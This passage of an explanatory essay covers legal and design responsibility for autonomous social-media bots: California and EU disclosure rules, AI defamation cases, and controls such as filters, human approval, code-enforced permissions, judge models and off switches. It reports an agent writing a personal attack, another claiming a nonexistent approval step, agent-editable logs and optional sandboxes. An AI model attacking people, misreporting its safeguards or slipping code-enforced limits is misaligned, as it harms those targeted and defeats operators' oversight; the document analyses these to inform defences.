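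A responsibility gap therefore depends less on how autonomous a bot is than on how far its action departs from what its operator wanted. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted bug fixes, but the bot made a personal attack. The Iranian agents were created to make their posts, so even much greater autonomy would not have opened a gap over those posts. The question could still arise if one of them did something outside its purpose, such as encouraging a distressed follower to hurt themselves. Even then, the operators would have a weaker excuse than an honest hobbyist, because they were already wrong to deceive that follower.

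One of the Israeli cases is less clear because the company disputes its purpose. The campaign used agents to comment on Israel's coming election from accounts, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. The report traced it to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders came from the spyware company NSO Group. In *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek said that the firm "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. By his account, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked, and they had little success.

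Posting on both sides of an election could have been a test of the technology, an attempt to stir up an argument, or a demonstration for customers. The motive affects how much blame the company deserves, but not whether it is responsible for the comments, since it says it bought the accounts and gave agents control of them. Real people read those comments whatever the motive, as they did in the Zurich experiment.

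Model developers are in a different position from operators. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times that people can run open models on private hardware, where no company can shut them down. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has more ways to stop misuse. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had disrupted a Russian and an Iranian operation that used its models. One of the operations had invented journalists to plant articles.

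A developer is still responsible for a model it has released openly, even though it no longer controls the model. As in the reply to Matthias about releasing bots, the developer knew that it would not be able to intervene later and that some of the many users would run propaganda. Not every open release is wrong, since the same models are cheap, private and useful to many people who do no harm. But because the developer can't withdraw the model, it has to weigh those benefits against the misuse before releasing it.

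## What the law asks of designers, operators and platforms

A person can owe compensation without deserving much blame, so someone may still have to pay for the harm a bot does even when there is no culprit. A hypothetical case shows what the existing rules cover.

Suppose a small Californian seed company runs the gardener bot to sell bulbs. The account is called Rosie and shows the woman in the straw hat. Someone asks where to buy tulips, and the bot replies in public: "Not from Marta Lind. She has a criminal record for selling diseased bulbs." Lind owns a nursery and has no criminal record. People in California and Germany read the reply, and some of her customers cancel their orders. Nobody at the company wrote the reply or read it before it appeared.

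### Can the company blame the bot?

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. That covers the seed company, and it would cover the model developer too if Lind sued both.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind the section, found no case where this defence had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt comes from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It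 awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

In the passage of *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* quoted by Low (2024), Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who rejected this defence, wrote that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the submission remarkable. The committee repeats a news report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but this best-known version of the defence may be Rivers's wording.

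Sookman (2024) considers *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision helps Lind only a little, because Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's own website, whereas Rosie posts on somebody else's. Air Canada could also have checked its chatbot against its own fare policy, but the seed company has no list of true facts about rival nurseries to check Rosie against.

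Section 1714.46 still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill would exclude this evidence. Lind still has to prove every element of her case.

If a company's gardening bot invents a criminal record for a woman and she sues for negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take ordinary care, which depends partly on what it could foresee. The company can't defend itself by saying that the bot acted alone, even though nobody chose the bot's words. It can use that fact to argue that no reasonable company would have expected the accusation, because it had asked for cheerful gardening advice and the bot had accused nobody in several hundred test replies.

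Under the barred defence, the company would have won the case on that fact, however careless it had been. If the company instead uses the fact to argue about foreseeability, Lind's lawyer can examine the testing and ask whether anyone tried a question about a competitor.

The outcome may depend on how specifically the court describes the harm. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. That favours Lind, because "something false about a rival" is easier to foresee here than the particular sentence, but the company will propose a narrower description.

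The company could also blame others. If the person asking about tulips had baited the bot into attacking Lind, as Tay's users baited Tay, that would be evidence about causation. If the model invents criminal records unusually often, the company could blame the model's developer. Neither the company nor the developer could blame the model's autonomy, so each would have to argue that the other had not taken enough care.

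The section defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A bot with fixed replies probably doesn't meet that definition, and neither does the Random Darknet Shopper, which picked a listing at random. Their owners could still argue that the program acted alone, though that would be an odd claim about such simple programs.

### Does Rosie have to say she is a bot?

California has had a narrow bot disclosure law since July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity if the user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

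The seed company wanted to sell bulbs, and the name and photograph are good evidence that it wanted readers to mistake Rosie for a person. But it didn't know about the false criminal record, so it can hardly have intended to deceive anyone about it. If it had told the bot to claim that Rosie grew the bulbs in her own garden, the law would probably apply. A test that requires two kinds of intent is much harder to apply to a falsehood that the model generates without being told to.

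According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, the bot law gives private individuals like Lind no right to sue, though they may try the state's unfair competition law. The bot law also exempts the service providers of online platforms.

A 2025 California bill would have removed the intent test. The amended version would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure the bot identified itself at first contact and answered truthfully if asked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a disclosure rule for all bots would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

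The free speech dispute also depends on how much of a bot's output its maker intended and how much the machine produced. A scripted bot delivers a message that its maker wrote, so restricting the bot restricts the maker's speech. The committee thought this connection was weaker for a trained model, and cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken it. This makes it awkward for a maker to claim both free speech and freedom from liability. The more closely Rosie's sentences express the company's views, the stronger the company's free speech claim becomes, and the harder it is for the company to say it did not expect them.

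In the European Union, the company's intentions don't affect whether people must be told that Rosie is AI. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include "AI bots on social networks and media". The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt that the system is AI. Rosie's photograph of a woman in a straw hat creates too much doubt for the exception to apply.

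The Commission also expects an agent to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". For Rosie, that means naming the seed company. This seems to go further than Article 50, which the Commission summarises as a duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the duty more narrowly.

Each new person must receive the disclosure by the first interaction, and hiding it in terms and conditions isn't enough. Rosie replies to strangers who may never open her profile, so the label is safest in the reply itself. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including long conversations in which users may express emotional distress. It also wants the system to disclose its nature whenever someone asks.

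Because "interacting" requires an exchange in both directions, a bot that posts poems and never responds to anyone seems to fall outside this duty. Moltbook is harder to classify. The Commission excludes exchanges between agents whose outputs are not intended to reach people, but Moltbook's agents write for each other on a public site that people read. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might also fall outside the duty, because systems used only for scientific research are exempt, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

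Article 50 also requires labels on some AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, even if no one is conversing with the AI. Consumer safety is one such matter, so a post about diseased bulbs might need a label. The company could leave the post unlabelled if someone with relevant knowledge had reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone took editorial responsibility for it.

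The duties fall on different people:

| Party | Duty under Article 50, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| Provider: builds a bot, or has one built, and releases or runs it under its own name | Design the bot to identify itself; mark AI-generated output in machine-readable form |
| Professional deployer: uses a bot under its own authority | Label deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest |
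| Private person using a bot for purely personal purposes | None as a deployer |
| Model developer that supplies only a model | None, but the Commission encourages it to help others comply |
| Platform that only carries other people's posts | None, but the Commission encourages it to preserve labels |

The seed company is both provider and deployer, since it built Rosie and uses her for business. The phrase "under its own name" doesn't fit the company well, because it hides behind a fictional woman, but it would be odd if a provider could escape a disclosure rule by concealing itself.

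The exemption for hobbyists covers only the duties of deployers, and a private individual can also be a provider. Someone who uses a ready-made agent for fun is exempt, but someone who assembles one from parts might not be. OpenClaw's status under Article 50 is also unclear. Free and open-source AI systems must comply with the article, but components that aren't AI systems in themselves don't have to, and OpenClaw could be either because it needs a separate model.

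The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a seed company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000. None of that money would go to Lind. A label would not have protected her either, because readers would have learned from it that a bot had accused her, but not that the accusation was false.

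### Defamation by a text that nobody wrote or read

Defamation is a false statement about an identifiable person that reaches someone else and damages that person's reputation. In the United States, a plaintiff usually has to prove fault as well. A private individual generally needs to show negligence, while a public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, but nobody at the company had thought about the sentence in Rosie's reply when it appeared.

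In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was wrong. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, recounts the court's three grounds for rejecting the claim: a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

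Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The court replied that this would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because OpenAI would be liable however much care it took. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the proper comparison was with what a reasonable publisher would have done. Walters had offered no evidence about that, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led its industry in reducing such errors. Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by.

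Lind's case is stronger because Rosie's readers thought they were hearing from a gardener, whereas Riehl had seen repeated warnings about false answers. Lind has also lost orders and is probably a private individual, so negligence would be enough. The Daily Record (2025) suggests that someone who publishes an unverified AI-generated statement about a private individual could be negligent. But under the reasoning in *Walters*, Lind can't rely on the company's general knowledge that language models invent things. She needs evidence of what careful operators do, such as blocking claims about named people or having a person approve them, and little such evidence may exist.

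A public figure suing over a bot's false statements would do better to look for people who had been warned. In December 2023, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained publicly that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented shooting. Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the first of those statements appeared on 14 August 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss the case in July 2026. She reasoned that the letters might have reached people who could have corrected the problem and chose not to.

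Warnings can help establish a human state of mind behind a sentence that no human wrote, but someone who reads a letter about an invented assault doesn't learn from it that the model will invent a shooting next. After enough such inventions, people at Google could hardly have doubted that more would follow, but *Walters* suggests that knowing a model makes mistakes is not the same as knowing that a particular statement is false. How specific a warning must be is still undecided. Lind's own letter would arrive after the reply about her, so it would be most useful if the bot repeated the claim. If the company refused to retract the claim, that could also be evidence of malice.

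*Starbuck* is a weaker precedent than the headlines suggest. For this motion, Adams had to accept the allegations as true and decide only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed, which is the Delaware standard. Google had also agreed to assume, for the same motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. Two of the allegations rest on output from Google's own AI, which supposedly stated that it had an engineered bias and had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Adams let them stand until the evidence comes in, but they may not survive that stage, because a model can fabricate statements about itself as easily as accusations against others.

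Adams also counted the AI's invented sources in Starbuck's favour, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of malice. That inference is much less convincing for a language model than for a human author. An author knows when he has made up a source, but a model can produce a false reference without anyone at the company knowing.

A Minnesota case may provide a better test of damages. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after the AI Overview summary above its search results included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that Wolf River wants more than $100 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court.

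Lind might get quicker relief in Germany. In 2026, according to Security Management, a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI Overviews and held that such statements have no free speech protection. Google said it would appeal. German courts generally don't require fault for an order to stop, because the order concerns future publication. Under such an order, the company would have to keep the bot from repeating the claim, even if nobody knew it was false when it first appeared.

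Lind would have more trouble suing the platform. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects sites from liability for what others post, and Rosie belongs to the seed company rather than the platform. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Their argument matters most for a company whose own model wrote the text, as when Grok replies on X.

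### What if Lind can't find the operator?

Now suppose an anonymous hobbyist runs Rosie on OpenClaw, switching among models from three companies. Lind no longer knows whom to sue. In the United States, he or she can usually sue an unnamed person and ask a court to order the platform to hand over the account's records. Those records may lead only to a disposable email address and a rented server in another country.

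Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The deletion probably destroyed the best evidence of who wrote which lines of the persona file.

When a bot uses models from several suppliers, a plaintiff may be unable to prove whose model caused the harm, even if all the suppliers are known. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If Rosie used the three models equally often and no logs survive, the chance that any one of them wrote the sentence is about 33 per cent. Lind would therefore lose against each supplier, although one of the models certainly wrote it. No supplier could plead that its model acted autonomously, but under section 1714.46 each could still dispute causation.

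California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1948 for a man shot by one of two hunters who had both fired carelessly in his direction. It required the hunters to prove which of them had not shot him. Lind could try the same argument, but she would have to show that all three suppliers had been careless. Each would reply that it had sold the same model to thousands of customers without complaint and had seen only a third of Rosie's work.

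Disclosure rules have a similar gap, because Article 50 puts no duty on a company that only supplies a model or a platform that only carries the post. The hobbyist may well have a duty as a provider, but regulators would have to identify them before imposing a fine. The Commission suggests that agents could use verifiable digital credentials to prove whom they act for. This would help with honest operators, but anonymous ones could leave the credential out unless platforms refused accounts without it.

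Moltbook has tried to assign responsibility through its terms of service. In a January copy of its *Terms of Service* (2026), AI agents were "responsible for the content they post" and their owners were responsible for monitoring them. An agent has no money and can't appear in court, so making it responsible for its posts gave an injured person nobody to sue. After Meta bought the site, new terms in March made users "solely responsible" for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", as quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*.

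The new wording is clearer, but it is an agreement between the site and its users. It may help Moltbook if someone sues the site, but it doesn't help Lind identify the agent's owner. The X account that links an agent to its owner can be anonymous.

The platform is often the only party that Lind can both identify and reach in time. It may not owe her compensation, but it can delete the reply and suspend the account without knowing who runs Rosie or which model wrote the sentence.

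## Designing a bot whose output cannot be listed in advance

A platform usually deletes a harmful post after people have read it, so the bot's designer and operator have a better chance of preventing the harm. But the openness that makes a bot dangerous also makes it useful or funny. A gardener bot that can answer any message can invent a divorce. Restricting it to fifty approved lines would prevent that, but would soon bore its readers. Its maker has to decide which kinds of openness are worth the risk.

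The computer scientist Miranda Mowbray worked through this problem in *Ethics for Bots* (2002), long before language models. Most of her examples come from Little Italy, an Italian MOO. A MOO is a text-only online world where people move between rooms, talk, and program their own objects, including bots.

### Bots in Little Italy

Gnagna was a Little Italy bot with limited conversation and a habit of stealing users' possessions. People sent it messages pleading for their things back. When friends told one user that Gnagna was a girl who fancied him, he decided she must be encrypting her remarks and asked Mowbray how to decode them. Gnagna also learned from experience, and its programmer admitted he did not always know why it did what it did.

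Other bots did more damage without stealing anything. Little Italy had its own currency, which people could earn by working in a virtual factory, and some users built bots that worked there 24 hours a day. The bots earned so much that the currency collapsed, and people went back to barter before the community's economists had worked out the cause. Checking each action separately would not have stopped these bots, because no single shift at the factory did any harm.

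In Cpdee, a Brazilian community, Mowbray watched a user build a bot to make another bot spam. The older bot always answered a question containing one word with a phrase containing a second word. The new bot responded to the second word by asking two questions containing the first. Starting from one answer, the number doubled each round and would have reached 1,024 in the tenth. This user did it on purpose, but Mowbray pointed out that two bots could get into such a loop without either designer intending it. Each designer could have tested their own bot thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

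Policing these bots was hard because an account no longer represented one person. One user can run several bots, several people can program or influence the same bot, and a human can take over a bot's account for part of the time. It was also hard to act in time. Little Italy banned a user who had built a bot to spy on others, but only after he had misused the private conversations it overheard. A rule against all listening bots would have caught him earlier, but it would also have ruled out bots like Cobot, which collected statistics about conversations in another community, LambdaMOO. Cobot's programmers let people opt out and generally let them ask only about themselves, though some users thought this protection was too weak.

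Mowbray doubted that anyone could build a bot that was interesting and never misbehaved, so she wanted bots that people could change quickly in an emergency. Users should be able to reach a responsible human through the bot, and its design should let someone disable one action without affecting the others. If the programmer is away, the community's staff should be able to intervene.

A reviewer of Mowbray's paper objected that the staff might misuse a bot, for example to gather marketing data. She proposed letting them disable groups of actions but not reprogram the bot, and making them accountable to the users. The designer then has to group the actions carefully, because disabling one group can make a bot worse. For example, a news bot might still be able to post stories but no longer be able to post corrections.

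### Customs of bot makers in the 2010s

Lloyd, who made the Slack bot almosthuman, described her earlier method as feeding a bot text and then designing constraints on how it could recombine it. She enjoyed seeing a slightly distorted reflection of people or systems. Many art bots of the time depended on the same effect, so their makers looked for constraints that kept most of the surprise.

One common limit was a word filter. The bot maker Darius Kazemi released a free one in 2013, with a list of offensive words and a short program that rejects any text containing one, even inside a longer word. The filter rejects some harmless sentences, but this hardly matters for a recombining bot, which can produce another at once.

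Makers also tried to leave people alone unless they had opted in. Kazemi advised that same year that a bot should not mention or follow people who had not asked for it, use hashtags that others were already using, or exceed Twitter's rate limits. Following a bot could in some sense count as opting in. @wowwwrude, for example, replied "wow rude" to its own followers.

Neither custom would have caught every harmful message. Blocking a list of slurs would not have stopped the Amsterdam bot's threat, which used only ordinary words. Opting in protects the person a bot replies to, but not a third person whom the reply accuses of a crime. It also suits activist bots poorly, because a bot that recruits volunteers has to approach strangers. The bot's makers can argue that their cause justifies the intrusion, but anyone with a cause can make the same argument.

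Lloyd suggested questions for makers to ask themselves before releasing a bot, including what the most inappropriate thing it might do is, who would be responsible, and whose secrets its memory might reveal. The maker of a bot that shuffles a fixed text can partly answer these questions by reading the text. A language-model bot might post almost anything, so its maker has to rely on controls around the model.

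### Limits on what the bot can post

The most reliable of these controls is a closed set of outputs, which fixes the bot's text but need not restrict its input. A language model could read an unhappy message and choose the best of 500 prewritten replies. No experiment is needed to show that it would not claim to be divorced or accuse a nursery owner of selling diseased bulbs, because those lines are not in the set and it can send nothing else.

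However, somebody has to have read the closed set, which was impossible with Luda's 100 million stored messages. At ten seconds a line, one person can read fewer than 3,000 in an eight-hour day. The bot can still choose the wrong line for the occasion. A closed set also removes surprise, which some bots need. Almosthuman would have had no purpose with a closed set, because its group enjoyed hearing its own way of talking come back slightly wrong.

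A filter checks the model's finished text before the account posts it. It can also keep abusive messages out of the memory a bot learns from. A list of slurs would have stopped some of Tay's worst tweets and the slur in Luda's replies, but not "Yuck, I really hate them". Adding ordinary words to the list soon blocks harmless posts. For example, a gardening bot that can't use the word "kill" will struggle to explain how to deal with slugs. A second language model can judge a sentence in context, but it adds expense to every post and also makes mistakes. Neither kind of filter can detect a false claim about someone's past without the facts to compare it with.

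A person who approves each post can catch things that filters miss, such as a joke that would be cruel on the day of a disaster. Requiring approval would have stopped the attack on Scott Shambaugh if the agent acted alone. The Zurich experiment is less encouraging, because reviewers checked posts only for harm and let invented biographies through.

Approval also takes time. Reviewing twenty posts a day at thirty seconds each takes ten minutes, which most operators can spare, but a bot that answers strangers at night loses much of its value if every reply waits until morning. The code itself has to hold each post until the operator approves it, because a bot can describe an approval step that doesn't exist, as one Moltbook agent did, according to its operator.

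### Rules the model reads and rules the code enforces

An operator can write "never attack anyone" in a persona file, but the rule's effect depends on how the model interprets it. OpenClaw places the file in the same context as the agent's memory, its conversations and strangers' posts, and the model interprets the rule along with everything else there. Its interpretation determines whether harsh criticism of a maintainer counts as an attack, and which line takes priority if another calls for strong opinions. Training usually makes a model give the operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's post, but not always. For this reason, *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) calls a rule in the persona file a "soft constraint".

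A permission check in code is a hard limit. If a rule of five posts a day is in the persona file, the model has to work out how many posts it has made, decide whether a reply counts, and then stop. A counter in the publishing tool blocks the sixth post even if the model tries to publish it. Similarly, an agent whose only outside tool posts to one account can't open a second account or email anyone.

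The code that enforces a limit has to be outside the agent's reach, or the limit holds only as long as the agent leaves that code alone. Ge examined OpenClaw's code in March 2026 and found that its sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, was optional and off by default.

Ge also tested a check that falls between the two kinds of rule. Before an agent takes a risky action, a separate language model compares the action with the agent's original task and allows or blocks it. On a set of 1,081 sample actions, five such models blocked between 93 and 98.5 per cent of the malicious actions that came from planted instructions or corrupted reference material. Malicious plug-ins were harder to detect. False alarms are the main drawback. Ge calculates that if one action in a hundred were malicious, only 22.7 per cent of the actions blocked by the best locally run model would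 be malicious.

Here the code guarantees that each risky action goes to the judge, but the judge's decision still depends on interpretation. The judge checks whether an action fits the task, not whether it is decent. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog often, so a judge of this kind might well have allowed the attack.

Fixed checks add very little delay. With all of Ge's controls in place, an action typically took about 980 milliseconds, and everything except the judge accounted for only about 18 of them. The drawback is that somebody has to think of each forbidden action in advance, and the bot then can't take it even when it would be sensible. Fixed checks also don't help with manner, because code can check who will receive a message or how long it is, but no short program can test whether it is kind. Plain-language rules are still the practical way to ask for kindness, so it makes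 sense to use them for how the bot should write, and code for what it must never be able to do.

Locking the persona file sets a hard limit that prevents the bot from rewriting its design based on its memory. The operator can do this with little effort through the computer's file permissions, whereas an instruction not to edit the file is just another soft rule. A lock would have mattered in MJ Rathbun's case only if the agent edited the file to make itself more combative. The drawback for the operator is that the agent can no longer adjust its own character in the file, though it can still keep notes, which can also change how it behaves. The Columbia experiment can't show how much drift a lock prevents, because no agent in it had permission to edit its file.

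### Limits on pace

A rate limit restricts how often a bot posts, regardless of content. At one tweet a minute, Tay would have sent only 960 before Microsoft suspended it, and a few employees could have read them all. A limit would also have slowed the loop in Cpdee enough to make it only a nuisance. Cobot's programmers found gentler methods after users made it spam by repeatedly questioning it aloud. One command silenced the bot for a random length of time, and a list of regular users could make it ignore a particular person. Any such limit delays replies, which matters most when many people need an answer at once.

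Limiting each bot separately doesn't help when there are thousands of them. In September 2026, agents on iLands, a platform where people create agents that look for paid work, sent unsolicited offers to journalists and academics. Ernie Smith writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen in three days, including one that began by correcting the poem on his website's error page. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the New York University academic Jeff Sebo counted about 40 in roughly a week, mostly asking for money.

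The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and told him that a review had found no "platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true of each email, but the platform had given its agents a reason to send them. In a post that Smith (2026) reproduced, Tang explained that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 of the site's tokens and that agents spend about 230 a day on average. At that rate, an agent that earns nothing runs out of tokens in two to six weeks and enters "Deep Rest".

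The site had more than 27,000 agents by then. If each had emailed Sebo once a year, he would have received 74 emails a day. A useful limit would apply to the total number of messages each recipient gets from all agents, which only the platform can count. iLands added an unsubscribe link after the complaints, but limits on sending were still under review in mid-September.

### Records, owners and off switches

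A developer can use a log to find which part of a bot was responsible for an action, as the developer of one learning bot did after the bot turned racist, but a log can't prevent the action. For this purpose, the log has to include the full context that the model read, which OpenClaw does not keep. Storage isn't an obstacle, because saving 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text, at each of 48 heartbeats a day adds up to about 7 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the log will contain other people's messages.

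The agent must also be unable to change the log. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. An agent's own assurance cannot replace a protected log. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an email in which an agent called Kudzu objected to an article about whether anyone can know that an agent acted autonomously, and offered itself as "an instrumented case". A reader would need to see records that Kudzu could not edit before believing that claim.

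Naming an owner changes the operator's incentives but doesn't change how the bot works. In *Bad Bots* (2013), an article for SCL, a British society of technology lawyers, Mowbray gave one reason for insisting on an owner. If people did not have to answer for highly autonomous bots, they could set them up to commit crimes and then blame the bots. A named owner also gives an injured person somebody to write to. Shambaugh had nobody to write to for six days, whereas Sebo's public complaint got an apology and at least an unsubscribe link.

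Some makers, such as those who criticise a violent government, have good reason to stay anonymous. They can still provide a contact address that somebody checks, and a host they trust can hold their real name. This protects them from readers, but not from a court or a dishonest host.

An off switch can stop the whole bot or, as Mowbray advises, one group of its actions. If someone other than the operator could have used one, it would have spared Shambaugh the six days in which MJ Rathbun kept running. The switch should cancel the key that lets the bot post, because a message asking an agent to stop is text for the model to interpret. Hostile people might get a bot they dislike switched off, much as hostile reports preceded Twitter's removal of ImpostorBuster. Letting several trusted people pause the bot, but only the owner delete it, would limit the damage from a mistake.

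### What platforms can require

A platform can ask operators to label their bots. Mastodon, software that runs many independent social media servers, has a setting that marks an account as automated. Twitter introduced a label in 2022 that also named the account behind the bot. Both depend on the operator's honesty, so they do little against an operator who wants the bot to pass for a person. They still help users mute labeled bots and help administrators set separate limits for those bots. However, a label can make people respond less warmly to a bot.

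Registration requires more of the operator. On English Wikipedia, operators must apply before a bot starts editing other people's articles. Experienced volunteers examine the proposed task, usually ask for a short trial, and then approve the bot for that task only. The system suits Wikipedia because its bots do narrow jobs in public and any administrator can block one that goes beyond its task. Approving a task would be much harder for a bot that is supposed to chat.

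The agent forum 1F916, which the writer Howard Rheingold (2026) posted about in August, is at the other extreme. According to its front page, it has no accounts and "the key is the citizen". A key can show that two posts came from the same holder, but not whom to contact if one is libellous.

Most sites are somewhere in between, and in late summer 2026 many small ones had to decide quickly. The fediverse is a network of independently run servers, many using Mastodon, whose users can talk to each other. On 30 August Michael Szell (2026) reported that attempts by AI bots to join one of these servers, datasci.social, had risen by more than 1,000 per cent in a few weeks. The server added a rule that only humans could join, though Szell remarked that it wouldn't deter the bots.

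A week later, an administrator of the Welsh server toot.wales, jaz (2026), described an agent that had tried to open an account. After its suspension, it appealed, arguing that it had done nothing the server's policy on automated posting prohibited, and emailed the help line. Nobody has named its operator or established whether a person prompted the appeal. Either way, blocking the account had created more work. The appeal also exposes a weakness in lists of forbidden behaviour. A language model can easily write a plausible argument that its case is not on the list, whereas a rule about who may have an account leaves less to dispute.

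Around 10 September, a wave of bulk registrations reached other servers. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), an advice page from a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, warned that each countermeasure soon stopped working and that the person responsible might be reading the moderators' posts. One administrator rejected dozens of sign-ups by hand, then wrote an automatic rule that blocked 59 more attempts in about eight hours. mastodon admin (2026), who runs the Italian server mastodon.uno, reported on 21 September that the better-equipped servers had coped but another Italian server, poliverso.org, had gone offline several times.

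IFTAS classes the wave as account creation by AI agents. That is plausible, but the rule that blocked the 59 attempts detected a common programming library that any script can use, so the attempts don't show whether a model chose to open the accounts or somebody wrote a loop to do it. No good evidence shows that the wave came from iLands either, although both happened in the same weeks.

Most of the people who deal with all this are unpaid. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, summarises an IFTAS survey of more than 400 servers that together host about a third of the network's known accounts. The survey identified automated spam and AI agents as the main challenges for moderators. On 58 per cent of the servers with more than ten accounts, all the moderators were volunteers. In the past year, 27 per cent of respondents had felt close to burnout because of their community work, and another 14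 per cent had experienced it. Bots were only one cause of this, but 60 per cent wanted a shared service to handle defence against bots and spam.

Sarah Gilbert (2026), who moderates a forum for history questions on Reddit, describes similar pressure there in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. She cites estimates that AI writes about 5 per cent of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia but as much as 40 per cent on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteers for the difference. The sites differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much moderators achieve, but it gives some idea of how much work they might face if they were less successful.

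A ban on all bots is most effective against the harmless ones, though its simplicity makes it attractive to a tired volunteer. The owner of an earthquake bot will read the rule and leave, while a spammer will ignore it. Mowbray pointed out in an article for SCL that most bots on the internet are harmless and many are useful or entertaining, including Twitter bots that performed plays and one kind that set off a bubble machine when somebody tweeted. A ban would also have removed the news bot @congressedits and the haiku of @poem_exe.

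A ban on bots is easier to defend on a small server than on a large platform, because the owner of a good bot can move to another server and still reach the same readers. Even on a small server, banning only unapproved bots would be better than banning all of them. A named person could write to the administrator, explain what the bot does and ask for approval. An agent could write that letter too, so the administrator would need some way to check that a person is behind it, such as a short call. An administrator who receives three such requests a year can probably manage that.

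### A bot for planning applications

Suppose a small-town newspaper wants a bot to post each new planning application, a request to the council for permission to build. The council publishes these online, but in language that most residents find tedious. The bot collects the day's applications and, for each one, fills in a template with the address, the deadline for comments and a link. A language model adds one sentence explaining the proposal.

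That sentence is the only part of the output that cannot be listed in advance. The paper could have let the bot answer questions too, which readers would have liked, but strangers' messages would then have influenced its text. Instead, the bot sends a fixed reply with the editor's address.

| Control | The newspaper's choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Closed outputs | Everything except one sentence of up to 25 words | Conversation with readers |
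| Filter | Reject a sentence with a person's name, or a number that is not in the application | Some accurate sentences |
| Approval | An editor compares each sentence with the application | About four minutes a day |
| Instructions | A short file that the bot can't edit | Learning from the editor's corrections |
| Permissions in code | Read one council website; post to one account | Background from other sources |
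| Rate limit | Fifteen posts a day | Speed after a sudden rush of applications |
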